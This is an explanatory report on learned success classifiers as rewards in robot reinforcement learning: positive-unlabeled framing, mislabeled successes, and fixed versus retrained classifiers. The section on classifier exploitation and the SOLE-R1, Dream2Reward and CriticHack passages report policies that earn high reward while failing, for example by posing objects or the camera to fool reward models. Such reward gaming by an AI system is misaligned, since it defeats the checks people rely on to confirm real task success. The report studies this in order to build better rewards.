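# The positive-unlabeled view of success classifiers trained on states the agent visits

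## What is a success classifier, and where do its negative examples come from?

A success classifier is a model that takes in the state of an environment, often as a camera image, and estimates how likely that state is to be a success at a given task. Researchers in reinforcement learning, especially in robotics, use this estimate as a reward, so the agent gets more reward for reaching states that the classifier scores as successes. To train the classifier, they need examples of success, which people can usually supply, and examples of failure, which often come from the agent's own attempts. But an agent that learns will eventually succeed, and from then on some of the states labeled as failures are successes. The positive-unlabeled view therefore treats the states from the agent's attempts as unlabeled. They are a mixture of successes and failures in unknown proportion, and the training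 method has to account for this.

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes a *state*, written s, and chooses an action using its *policy*, the rule (nowadays a neural network) that maps states to actions. It then receives a numerical *reward*, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an episode. Later rewards usually count slightly less, with a discount factor such as 0.99 per step. Many algorithms also keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps that they sample repeatedly, so it contains states from both the early, poor policies and the newest one.

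A *binary classifier* sorts inputs into two classes, positive (here, success) and negative. It learns from examples of both and, for an input s, outputs a number D(s) between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that s is positive. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, has a term −log D(s) for each positive example and −log(1−D(s)) for each negative one, so a confident mistake increases the loss greatly.

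### Why people supply examples instead of writing a reward

Hand-written rewards easily go wrong. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) gives the textbook example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that is rewarded for picking up dirt, so it dumps the dirt out and picks it up again. Camera images present a more basic problem, because a program that rewards "the mug is on the coaster" must first locate the mug and the coaster. Earlier projects used special instruments for this, and each new task needs new ones. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists thermal cameras to track fluids, motion capture to track objects, and accelerometers to tell whether a door had opened. Rewards for partial progress take time to design and do not carry over to other tasks, which is why the robot-learning paper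 *VE2VF* (2026) uses a success classifier instead.

People can often recognize success even when they could not write a program to test for it. But they cannot label every state, because a typical run collects tens or even hundreds of thousands of them, according to Singh and colleagues. The user therefore supplies a set of success examples before training, and the classifier then judges success. Singh and colleagues started with 80 success images for each of their real-robot tasks. Fu and colleagues used 500 success states for a simulated four-legged walker and 10,000 for a simulated arm that pushes an object using camera images.

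Full demonstrations are another option, but they require someone who knows how to steer the robot through the task. Success examples show only the outcome, and they can cover several correct ones. In one of Singh and colleagues' tasks, the robot must put a book into any empty slot on a shelf, which a single goal photograph cannot express. Many arrangements also satisfy the instruction "build an L-like shape from red blocks" in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018).

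### From a probability to a reward

Three ways of turning D(s) into a reward recur in this literature. The table gives their values, with natural logarithms.

| D(s) | log D(s) | −log(1−D(s)) | 1 if D(s) > 0.5, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 2.30 | 1 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 4.61 | 1 |

None of these rewards increases when D falls, but they behave differently when summed over an episode. Singh and colleagues use log D, partly because log-probabilities often rise smoothly as the agent nears the goal, which gives it some guidance. The form −log(1−D) is common in imitation learning. It is steep near D = 1, where log D is fairly flat, so raising D from 0.9 to 0.99 doubles the reward. Bahdanau and colleagues use the threshold, which depends only on whether D is above or below 0.5. *PAKT* (2026), a paper on robotic assembly, instead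 gives a reward of 1 only when D is above 0.85, for all four of its tasks.

The sign of the reward matters wherever the agent can lengthen or shorten an episode. Since −log(1−D) is never negative, extra steps can raise the total reward but not lower it; log D is never positive, so it has the opposite effect. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) give a small example in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. An expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The classifier compares how often each move occurs in the two paths. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of both, so D is 0.5. The final move makes up half of the expert's path and a quarter of the other, so D is 2/3. The expert never makes the backward move, so D is 0 there. With −log(1−D) as the reward and a discount factor of 0.99, the total is about 1.78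 for the expert's path and about 2.44 for the longer one, so the agent is rewarded for the detour.

Using log D as the reward instead encourages the agent to end the episode early by whatever means. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that in some environments even a constant reward can beat either form. Experiments in this field therefore need care, because a good score may come more from the sign of the reward than from anything the classifier has learned.

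### Where the negatives come from

Success examples supply one class. For the other, researchers draw on three sources.

A person can label failures. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an operator steers the robot through the task with a hand controller and clicks a button when the robot has succeeded. Images at the click are labeled 1 and all others 0. For some tasks, the team also recorded extra false positives and false negatives to improve the classifier. These labels are among the most reliable available, but they cover only the failures that come up while the operator is recording. An agent in training may reach states unlike any of these, and the classifier may score some of them as successes.

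A random policy can supply failures without anyone labeling them. Fu and colleagues train their baseline classifier on success states and an equal number of states from a random policy, which they treat as failures. Random motion seldom completes a task, so nearly all of these failure labels are correct. But it also seldom comes close, so the negatives include few near misses, the examples a classifier most needs to tell a mug on the coaster from a mug beside it.

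The remaining source is the agent itself. Fu and colleagues' own method, VICE, takes its negatives from the current policy, and Bahdanau and colleagues take theirs from what they call a constantly changing buffer of the policy's states. With a replay buffer, as in the version by Singh and colleagues, the loop runs as follows:

1. The agent acts for a while and its states go into the buffer.
2. The classifier trains on a batch of success examples with the label 1 and a batch from the buffer with the label 0.
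3. The agent's policy trains on steps from the buffer, with rewards computed afresh from the updated classifier.
4. The loop starts again.

The negatives now update as the agent visits new states, without human labor, but they lag behind its current policy. Kostrikov and colleagues describe the buffer as a mixture of all the policies that have appeared during training. Strictly, one should reweight the old states to match the current policy. Kostrikov and colleagues and Singh and colleagues all omit the weights, and Kostrikov and colleagues report that this works well in practice. "Visited states" will therefore mean everything in the buffer, old and new, unless a method draws only on the newest policy.

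### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Much of the evidence on wrongly labeled successes comes from a neighboring method, generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, start from recorded demonstrations by an expert. A classifier, here called the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for pairs that look like the expert's. The two take turns: the agent runs its policy, the discriminator takes a training step on the new data, the policy takes a step towards higher reward. In the convention used here, with the expert labeled 1 and the agent 0, the discriminator maximizes

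E_agent[log(1−D)] + E_expert[log D],

where E is an average over the data named in the subscript. (Ho and Ermon label the two the other way round and treat log D as a cost.) The process settles when the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart.

GAIL's training loop is nearly that of a success classifier trained on the agent's states, and VICE borrows from this family of methods, but the positives differ. GAIL's positives are whole demonstrations, so the opening frames, with the mug still far from the coaster, count as positive along with the last. Bahdanau and colleagues describe the difference as "how" versus "what". GAIL rewards acting as the expert acts, whereas their classifier, which sees only states and has only goal states as positives, rewards the outcome. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) narrows this difference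 by giving the discriminator the full episode and rewarding the agent only at the last step. That reward comes close to measuring whether the episode succeeded, so results from this version of GAIL bear more directly on success classifiers than results from the original.

### Successes among the negatives

Żołna and colleagues use the term *false negatives* for successful agent episodes that the discriminator is trained on as negative examples, and this report also uses it for single states. The error is in the training label, whereas a false negative ordinarily means an error made by the classifier. A *false positive*, by contrast, is a failure that the classifier scores as a success. An agent exploits the classifier when it collects high reward from false positives instead of doing the task. False negatives are rare at the start of training because the agent rarely succeeds. They become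 more common as the agent improves, so they distort the reward just as the agent is getting good.

*Positive-unlabeled learning*, or PU learning, means training a classifier from some examples known to be positive and others that could be either positive or negative. In *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2018) give the example of medical records, which list only diagnosed diseases. Diabetes often goes undiagnosed, so a patient whose record doesn't mention it may still have it. Bekker and Davis call treating every unlabeled example as negative the "most simple, and most naive" assumption, but people often make it because it lets them use standard software. Labeling every visited state 0 makes the same assumption, so this report calls a classifier trained that way the *naive classifier*. Xu and Denil drop the assumption in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Conference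 on Robot Learning, 2020) and treat the agent's data as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures.

To write the mixture down, let p(s) be the distribution of success examples, u(s) the distribution of visited states, and n(s) the distribution of those visited states that are failures. Let η be the true share of successes among the visited states, which the PU literature calls the *class prior*. Then

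u(s) = η p(s) + (1 − η) n(s).

Samples from p(s) and from u(s) are at hand. Nobody has a sample known to come from n(s), and nobody knows η.

The equation uses p(s) for both the user's success examples and the successes the agent reaches itself. This assumes that both have the same distribution, which is called the *representative positives assumption*. It fails if, say, the user photographed the mug at noon and the robot works at night. The user's examples and the visited states are also sampled separately, which statisticians call case-control sampling. *Single-sample versus case-control sampling scheme for Positive Unlabeled data* (2023) distinguishes this from the case where one sample contains both the labeled and the unlabeled examples. In case-control sampling, η describes only the visited states, so it stays the same whether the user supplies 80 success images or 10,000.

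η is the fraction of visited states that are successes, which differs from the agent's success rate. If the mug is on the coaster for only the last ten steps of a 100-step episode, that episode adds ten successes and ninety failures. An agent that succeeded this way in every episode would have η = 0.1.

This invented example, loosely modeled on the mug-pushing task of Singh and colleagues, illustrates the later arguments. A robot has to push a mug onto a coaster, and its crude camera shows the mug only as "on the coaster", "near" it or "far" from it. The camera shows one success in ten as "near", perhaps because the robot's arm hides the coaster's edge, and one failure in twenty as "on the coaster". Suppose that 40% of the visited states are successes, so η = 0.4.

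| | On the coaster | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes, p(s) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Failures, n(s) | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Visited states, u(s) | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

The bottom row follows from the mixture equation. For "on the coaster", it is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.36 + 0.03 = 0.39. The same calculation gives 0.04 + 0.27 = 0.31 for "near" and 0 + 0.30 = 0.30 for "far". Out of 100 visited states, 39 look as if the mug is on the coaster, and in 36 of those it really is. The naive classifier trains on all 100 states labeled as failures, and 40 of those labels are wrong.

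## Should the classifier be fixed, or retrained on what the agent does?

The wrong labels come from training the classifier on the agent's own states. One way to avoid them is to train the classifier beforehand on states a person has labeled, then leave it unchanged while the agent learns. Many robotics groups do this. Others keep retraining the classifier, because an agent that trains against a fixed classifier can find failures that the classifier scores as successes.

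### The case for a fixed classifier

A person's labels are mostly right, and they stay right however good the agent becomes. A fixed classifier also gives a state the same reward throughout training, which suits algorithms that estimate a state's value from many past steps. Training is easier to follow, too. If the average reward drops under a retrained classifier, either the policy has become worse or the classifier has become stricter, and you can't tell which from the reward curve alone.

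*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* presents HIL-SERL, a system that trains one classifier per task before it trains the policy. The classifier gives a reward of 1 on completion and 0 otherwise. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training on real robots, the system reached near-perfect success rates on almost all of its tasks, which included assembling a timing belt and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Besides this reward, the policy learns from 20 to 30 demonstrations and from an operator who takes over when it goes wrong. The demonstrations and interventions probably make exploitation of the classifier rarer, because they keep bringing the policy back to real successes.

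*PAKT*, published in September 2026, follows the same procedure. An operator again marks successes with a button during short runs recorded before policy training. These runs supply about 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives per task. The negatives deliberately include near misses, such as a half-inserted part, an unevenly seated part, or a memory module touching the wrong slot. Training the classifier takes only 100 optimization steps because most of the network is a pretrained image encoder that stays frozen. After that, the classifier is only used to compute rewards.

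The resulting policies succeeded in 98% to 100% of their test runs on four insertion tasks, with 100 test runs per trained policy. The figure for the memory module is a mean over five training runs, while the other three tasks had one training run each. PAKT's experiments compare robot controllers and ways of guiding the arm, but they all use the same kind of classifier. They show that a frozen classifier with good near misses can train a nearly perfect policy, but they don't show how well a retrained classifier would have done.

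### Classifier exploitation

A classifier that is right on 99% of its test images can still make a poor reward, because test images usually resemble the training images and the agent's states may not. Reinforcement learning makes this worse by moving the policy towards whatever scores highest, even if the score is wrong. Singh and colleagues argue that how much the agent exploits the classifier depends strongly on the negative examples, and that a fixed classifier avoids exploitation only if those examples cover the entire state space.

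The mug example shows how this happens. Suppose a random policy supplies the failures, and in 100 of its states the mug is "near" the coaster twice and "far" from it 98 times. The crude camera shows 10 of 100 success examples as "near". Of the 12 "near" states in the training data, 10 are successes, so the classifier learns D = 10/12, or about 0.83, for "near". With a reward threshold of 0.5, the agent can leave the mug beside the coaster and collect the full reward.

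Recording near misses among the failures would have prevented this. If the 100 failures had followed the failure distribution in the earlier table, 45 of them would have been "near", and D would have been 10/55, or 0.18. Retraining has the same effect without anyone recording near misses. Once the agent starts leaving the mug beside the coaster, "near" states accumulate in the buffer. When they make up 60 of every 100 negatives, D falls to 10/70, or 0.14, and the agent has to seek reward in other states.

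*ConRFT* (2025) fine-tunes a pretrained robot policy using a task-specific classifier as the reward, and lists this problem among its limitations. The robot might hold its gripper at a spot that triggers a false positive, and the policy could converge to that behavior.

Larger, general-purpose models have the same weakness. *SOLE-R1* (2026) compared the success reported by each reward model with the trained policy's true success. When GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro or Gemini Robotics-ER supplied the reward, the most common failure was high reported success with true success near zero. The policies had learned to place objects or the camera so that the model confidently reported success. *Dream2Reward* (2026) found a similar gap on a simulated task, closing a microwave. With an existing reward model, Robo-Dopamine, the 20% of policy checkpoints with the highest reward had a true success rate of 0.5%.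 With the paper's own reward model, the figure was 100%. The comparison covers only one task and was made by the new model's developers, but it shows that policies can earn high reward while almost never succeeding.

A fixed classifier can also miss a larger share of failures even when the agent isn't exploiting it. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to place a cube in a tray. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, judged each attempt from a low front camera. The policy learned only from attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes, not from the model's verdicts. The average success rate over 20 training runs was 97.0%, compared with 66.8% without training.

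In one type of failure, a "hover", the gripper still holds the cube above the tray floor. Hovers that the model accepted as successes fell from 5.0% of attempts to 0.9%, but the share of remaining hovers that it accepted rose from 31.1% to 50.0%. After training, the tray's rim hid the gap under the cube in a larger share of hovers. In a separate test, the model accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of the 160 above it.

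Part of this shift comes from how the experiment updates its policy, because refitting the policy to all attempts, successful or not, raised the accepted share to 41.4% by itself. The policy was also a scripted controller with a few adjustable settings, so the size of the effect may not carry over to neural networks. The result is still a warning about hand-recorded negatives. Guan and colleagues had earlier tested the same model on a prepared set of failures for this task and camera. The model accepted none of them, so it would have seemed safe to freeze, but all the hovers in that set were above the rim.

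A team that knows what the agent is exploiting can sometimes remove the loophole without retraining the classifier. *CriticHack* (2026) studied Robometer, a visual reward model that gave credit for moving the wrong object. After each attempt, the researchers copied the simulator state, returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting place, and scored the re-rendered images. In a stacking task where training with Robometer had made the agent stack the wrong object more often, three training runs with the repaired reward ended with no wrong-object stacks, and task success rose from 19% to 82%. A simpler rule that withheld reward whenever an unnamed object moved failed on a drawer task, because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers. Unlike retraining on visited states, re-rendering requires a simulator and a known loophole.

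### VICE: negatives from the current policy

Fu and colleagues derive VICE (variational inverse control with events) from a probability model in which a binary variable e indicates at each step whether the event the user wants has happened. The reward for taking action a in state s is log p(e=1 | s, a), and VICE learns this probability from success examples. Training alternates between the classifier and the policy, as in the replay-buffer loop described earlier, except that each success example pairs a state with an action and the negatives come only from the current policy's newest run.

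The classifier has a fixed form,

D(s, a) = p_θ(s, a) / (p_θ(s, a) + π(a | s)),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and p_θ is a learned function with parameters θ. The system already knows π, so it only has to learn p_θ. VICE uses log D − log(1−D) as the reward, which simplifies to log p_θ(s, a) − log π(a | s). The second part rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied, a common addition in reinforcement learning. The first part is the learned estimate of success.

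The policy's own states become the negatives because of how VICE fits p_θ. Write f for log p_θ, and let the model's distribution of successful states and actions be exp(f)/Z, where Z is the total of exp(f) over all states and actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Fitting this distribution to the success examples by maximum likelihood gives a loss with the gradient

−E_examples[∇f] + E_model[∇f].

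Each training step raises f on the success examples and lowers it on samples from the model itself. The lowering comes from Z, and without it f could rise everywhere. Drawing samples from a distribution over camera images is hard, so VICE trains the policy to produce them. A policy that maximizes f while keeping its actions varied moves towards the model's distribution, so its states can stand in for the model's samples.

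This derivation doesn't require the policy's states to be failures. They are samples from the model's current estimate of the success distribution, and once they match the success examples, the two terms cancel and f stops changing. So in theory, successes among the negatives do no harm. But the practical algorithm departs from the theory, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. The formula for D accounts for how likely the policy is to choose each action but not for how often it visits each state, so the negatives are biased. As a result, f can fall in a success state merely because the policy visits it often.

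Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier whose negatives came from a random policy. In the maze task, the agent steers a point to a goal using overhead images. The four-legged walker must reach a goal 3 meters away, and the arm must push a cylinder to a target. The table shows the average final distance to the goal over five runs, so lower is better. The agent in the last column received the true success signal, a reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere.

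| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Walker | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing arm | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

These figures are for the version of VICE whose goal is success at every step. A version whose goal is at least one success per episode also beat the fixed classifier on all three tasks. In that comparison, the walker trained on the fixed classifier finished an average of 3.93 from the goal, farther away than it started.

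The differences are large on the walker and the arm, but on the maze they are small compared with the variation between runs. VICE also beat the true success signal on the two harder tasks, which suggests that some of its advantage came from a smoother reward that guided the agent before it first succeeded. The experiment supports taking negatives from the current policy instead of a random one. It didn't test a fixed classifier given deliberate near misses like those in PAKT, so we don't know whether retraining would beat one.

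### Asking a person about the highest-scoring states

The original VICE needs thousands of success images. It also needs millions of steps, because it learns only from its newest data. Singh and colleagues adapted it to real robots in 2019 by drawing the negatives from a replay buffer. Their version also draws an action from the current policy for each success image, so the user has to supply only the images.

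Singh and colleagues then had the system ask a user for labels. At regular intervals, it takes the states visited since the last question, picks the one with the highest predicted probability of success, and asks the user whether it is a success. Machine learning systems more often ask about the examples on which the classifier is least certain. They found that this usual approach did not work very well, because the aim was to stop exploitation, not to classify every state accurately. An agent exploits false positives, which are by definition among the states the classifier scores as successes, and the system already has plenty of failures without asking.

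The three real-robot tasks were pushing a mug onto a coaster (about 90 minutes per run), draping a cloth over a box (about four hours) and placing a book on a shelf (about three hours). Each run included a question every 250 or 500 steps. The team compared four designs and measured each trained policy's success rate over ten trials.

| Task | Questions | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | VICE with questions |
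|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Cloth | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

Fu et al. and Singh et al. both call their fixed classifier "naive". Here, the word instead describes VICE, because VICE labels every visited state a failure.

In simulation, with only 10 success examples per task and five runs per method, VICE with questions again did best overall. It reached nearly 100% success at opening a door, while the fixed classifier failed at that task in all but one run. It also solved mug pushing in every run, as did VICE alone, which had failed at that task on the real robot. Each real-robot policy had only ten trials, so the percentages are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain the fixed classifier's zero successes on all three tasks.

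The user's answers help with both kinds of error. When the user answers "no" about a high-scoring state, that state is a false positive. In the questions-only design, it joins the training data as a negative, which lowers the score of similar states. When the user answers "yes", the state joins the success examples. Because the agent reached this success by itself, under the robot's own camera and lighting, adding it also makes the representative positives assumption more plausible.

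VICE with questions uses only the "yes" answers. A "no" changes nothing, since the buffer already supplies that state as a negative. So the improvement over VICE alone, from 0% to 100% on the mug and from 60% to 100% on the book, must come from the added successes. Singh and colleagues attribute VICE's lower success rates to overfitting, where the classifier memorizes a small, unchanging set of positives. The added successes may also help by correcting false negatives, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

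The correction would be strong for the states the user labels. Suppose training draws equal numbers of positives and negatives. By the end of the mug run, the classifier has at most 105 success examples (the original 80 plus 25 answers), while the buffer holds about 6,200 states. A state the user has confirmed as a success then appears as a positive about 60 times as often as it appears as a negative. Every success the user never sees stays in the buffer with the wrong label, and the classifier can score it correctly only if it resembles the confirmed ones.

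### Robotics practice in 2025 and 2026

Frozen, task-specific classifiers are common in recent work on real robots. PAKT and ConRFT score the agent's states with classifiers trained on separately collected data. VE2VF combines its binary success reward with human demonstrations and corrections, as HIL-SERL does. WoVR (2026) uses a HIL-SERL-style classifier inside a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's camera would show after each action. The policy trains on the predicted images, and the classifier scores them. In these designs, the agent's successes earn reward without entering the classifier's training data as failures.

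Some recent systems retrain on the agent's behavior, using true outcomes as labels. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) updates its reward model alongside the policy, using attempts labeled at the end as successes or failures. At each step, the model predicts the probability that the attempt will succeed. It is trained to match the true label at the last step and its own prediction for the next step at every earlier one. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) trains a classifier to separate the agent's successful episodes from its unsuccessful ones, then rewards the policy for visiting states and taking actions typical of the successful ones.

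Neither system mislabels the agent's successes, but both need a way to tell whether each attempt succeeded. This is easy in simulation, but on a real robot it takes a sensor, a person or another classifier. People turned to success examples partly to avoid needing these.

*FIERCE* (2026) comes fairly close to a direct comparison of fixed and retrained reward models on today's robots. Its evaluator adapts to the task, while the rival Robometer stays frozen in the simulated setup. On two real tasks, FIERCE averaged 92% success, against 83% for training guided by Robometer. But FIERCE scored 85% without its penalty for predicted failure, which removes most of the gap. The figures also come from a single random seed, and the two systems differ in more than whether the evaluator adapts, so the results are little evidence about the effect of freezing itself.

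Pretrained vision-language models are a third option, since a team can use one with little or no training data from its own task. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) advises checking the rewards they give against independent outcomes, because a model that is accurate on existing records may be unreliable once training takes the policy into new states. These models can also overrate failures and underrate successes. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a robot still holding a toy monkey above a towel, and two out of five to one that had opened a drawer as instructed.

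Examples of failure improve these models too. *Position* (2026), which argues that robot reward models need data on bad behavior, added failures to the prompt of the model GVL. On the two hardest tasks, tool use and pouring, written descriptions and videos of failures were not enough, but videos with a reward label for each moment raised accuracy by about 10%.

*VLAW* (2026) fine-tunes a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to judge whether whole attempts succeeded, and uses its judgments to supervise the policy. Direct yes-or-no answers accepted too many failures, so *VLAW* accepts an attempt only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. This greatly reduced false positives. But the direct answers had already rejected 7 of 22 real successes, and raising the threshold can't recover them, so the policy doesn't learn from those attempts.

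A team can also use the designs in sequence by freezing a retrained classifier and reusing it, as Bahdanau and colleagues did. The table lists each design's main risk.

| Design | What happens to the agent's successes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, with random-policy failures | They earn reward only | False positives, especially near misses |
| Fixed, with recorded near misses | They earn reward only | False positives in states that nobody recorded |
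| Pretrained vision-language model | They earn reward or supervise the policy, if the model accepts them | False positives; rejected successes if the threshold is high |
| Retrained on all visited states | They become negatives | False negatives, more of them as the agent improves |
| Retrained, with questions to a person | Confirmed ones become positives as well; the rest remain negatives | False negatives among the states that nobody checks |
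| Retrained on true outcomes | They count as successes | Few wrong labels, but every attempt needs a reliable outcome signal |

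## What happens to the learned reward once the agent begins to succeed?

When every visited state is added to the training data as a failure, the share of negatives that are mislabeled equals η, the share of visited states that are successes. An ideal classifier, with unlimited data and enough capacity to fit any function of the state, scores successes lower as the agent improves but still scores them higher than failures. Real training departs from this ideal in ways that damage the reward more.

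### The ideal naive classifier

Suppose each training batch contains equal numbers of success examples, labeled 1, and visited states, labeled 0. A state s then contributes

−p(s) log D(s) − u(s) log(1 − D(s))

to the average loss. The derivative with respect to D(s) is −p(s)/D(s) + u(s)/(1 − D(s)), which is zero at

D(s) = p(s) / (p(s) + u(s)).

The formula also appears in work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates data such as images and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated data from real data. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) gives the formula as the best possible discriminator when the distributions of real and generated data are known.

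Writing u(s) as a mixture of successes and failures gives

D(s) = p(s) / ((1 + η) p(s) + (1 − η) n(s)).

In a state that only successes produce, n(s) is 0, so D(s) = 1/(1 + η). This value is 1 before the agent first succeeds and falls to 0.71 at η = 0.4, 0.53 at η = 0.9, and 1/2 when every visited state is a success. A state that only failures produce scores 0 throughout. For states that both can produce, a higher ratio p/n gives a higher D for any η below 1, so the wrong labels change the scores but not their order.

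The table shows the mug example at each η, with the same camera and failure distribution throughout. The last three columns give the difference in reward between "on the coaster" and "near" for three forms of reward, including log D − log(1−D), which VICE uses.

| η | D, "on" | D, "near" | Gap in log D | Gap in −log(1−D) | Gap in log D − log(1−D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.947 | 0.182 | 1.65 | 2.74 | 4.39 |
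| 0.4 | 0.698 | 0.244 | 1.05 | 0.92 | 1.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.525 | 0.426 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.40 |

The gap in score between a success ("on") and a near miss ("near") shrinks from both sides. "On" loses score because the agent visits it more, while "near" gains score because the agent leaves the mug there less often. "Far" stays at 0, so the agent still has a strong reason to bring the mug close.

A reward of 1 whenever D exceeds 0.5 is the least affected by the agent's improvement. D exceeds 0.5 exactly when p(s) is greater than u(s), which for any η below 1 means exactly when p(s) is greater than n(s). So the ideal threshold reward doesn't change as the agent improves, although at η = 0.9 D for "on" is only 0.025 above the threshold. A stricter threshold fails at a much lower η. PAKT's threshold of 0.85 is safe with its fixed classifier, but here it would reject even a state that only successes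 produce once η passed 0.18.

How far η rises depends partly on whether the classifier classifies single states or whole episodes. In the earlier example, where the agent succeeds only in the last ten steps of each 100-step episode, η never exceeds 0.1 and a clear success still scores 0.91. If the agent reaches the goal early and stays there, most visited states are successes. If the classifier classifies whole episodes, as in the version of GAIL by Żołna and colleagues, η is the success rate among the stored episodes and can approach 1.

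### Why a smaller gap matters

Shrinking every reward by the same factor wouldn't change which policy is best, so a smaller gap between rewards isn't necessarily harmful by itself. It becomes harmful when something else in training stays the same size.

Classifier error, for example, can cause a network to rank "on" and "near" in the wrong order. This takes an error of 0.77 in the estimated difference between them at η = 0, but only 0.10 at η = 0.9.

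Another is the bonus that many algorithms give for varied actions. Suppose an agent chooses once between leaving the mug "on" and leaving it "near", with log D as its reward and a bonus of weight 1. The best policy chooses "on" with odds of e to the power of the reward gap, which works out to 84% of the time at η = 0, 74% at η = 0.4 and 55% at η = 0.9. These figures depend heavily on the weight. With a weight of 0.1, the largest in the learning experiments of Fu and colleagues, the agent would still choose "on" 89% of the time at η = 0.9.

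Under −log(1−D), the agent's incentive to prolong an episode also grows. Suppose the episode ends as soon as the mug is on the coaster. At η = 0, the reward is 2.94 for a step at "on" and 0.20 for a step at "near", so, ignoring discounting, the agent would have to wait beside the coaster for 15 steps to get more reward than it gets for finishing. At η = 0.9, the rewards are 0.74 and 0.55, and two steps of waiting are enough.

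Żołna and colleagues warn that rewards for successful episodes could fall as low as those for unsuccessful ones. This can happen only if success and failure look alike or the classifier falls short of the ideal. With the reward −log(1−D), an ideal classifier always gives a recognizable success at least 0.69 and a recognizable failure zero.

### Where real training departs from the ideal

If training draws k visited states for every success example, the formula becomes D = p/(p + ku). With k = 10 and η = 0.4, "on" scores 0.19 and "near" scores 0.03. Both scores are now below 0.5, so a threshold reward is zero everywhere. The gap in −log(1−D) falls from 0.92 to 0.18, while the gap in log D grows from 1.05 to 1.79. If a team trains on all its data, k rises as the buffer fills, because the set of success examples stays the same size. Drawing equal batches of visited states and success examples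 keeps k at 1.

The scores are guaranteed to keep their order only under the representative positives assumption, which an agent can violate by always succeeding in the same way. Suppose the mug's handle points left in half the success examples and right in the other half, and that the few failures that look like "on" are split in the same way. The agent always leaves the handle pointing left. At η = 0.9, "on, handle left" makes up 45% of the examples and about 81% of the visited states, so it scores 0.36, while "near" scores 0.43. The agent now gets more reward for a state that is a failure one time in three than for the success it produces reliably. In this example, the order flips once η passes 0.82.

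The highest score, 0.99, goes to "on, handle right", which is also a success. An agent that can reach this state will do so, and may end up alternating between the two successful states. If the agent can't reach it, its reward for doing the task correctly will fall.

The agent's successes may look unlike the examples, as in the earlier case of noon photographs and a robot that works at night. There, p(s) is close to 0 for everything the robot sees, including its successes, so an ideal classifier scores the photographs near 1 and the robot's states near 0. η hardly matters, because the successes score badly from the first one on.

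The formula assumes known distributions, but a real classifier is trained on a finite set of images. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* calls a discriminator trained this way an "empirical discriminator" to distinguish it from the ideal one. Given 80 photographs of success, a large network can memorize them and classify everything else as failure. It can also rely on any incidental difference between those photographs and the images the agent collects, such as lighting.

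As the agent improves, the classifier can reduce its training loss less and less by using features related to success. A classifier that outputs 1/2 for every state has a loss of log 4, or about 1.39, counting one success example and one visited state together. In the mug example, using the mug's position as well as possible reduces this loss by 0.93 at η = 0, by 0.37 at η = 0.4 and by only 0.04 at η = 0.9. Memorizing the photographs could remove nearly all of the loss at any η, so by the end almost all of the possible reduction comes from features unrelated to success. Xu and Denil argue, as do Żołna and colleagues, that once the agent's behavior resembles the expert's, the classifier can distinguish them only by details that don't matter to the task.

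Failures also become scarce. At η = 0.99, a batch of 100 visited states contains one failure on average, so the network gets little training signal for scoring failures low.

Most of these algorithms also train a value function, a network that estimates the total future reward from each state, and its estimates become outdated as the classifier changes. For an agent that can keep the mug on the coaster indefinitely, with −log(1−D) as the reward and a discount factor of 0.99, the total future reward is about 294 if the classifier stays as it was at η = 0, 120 at η = 0.4 and 74 at η = 0.9. A value function that learned the first figure is about four times too high by η = 0.9.

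Xu and Denil's algorithm computes the reward for each batch from the current classifier, which keeps the rewards up to date. But the usual update for a value function adds the reward to the network's estimate for the next state, and that estimate still reflects older rewards. The values of states that the agent visits often are soon corrected, but rarely visited states may keep their old, inflated values for longer and draw the agent away from what it does well. This follows from how the algorithms work, and the size of the effect will depend on how fast the classifier and the value function each learn.

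### Can the reward recover?

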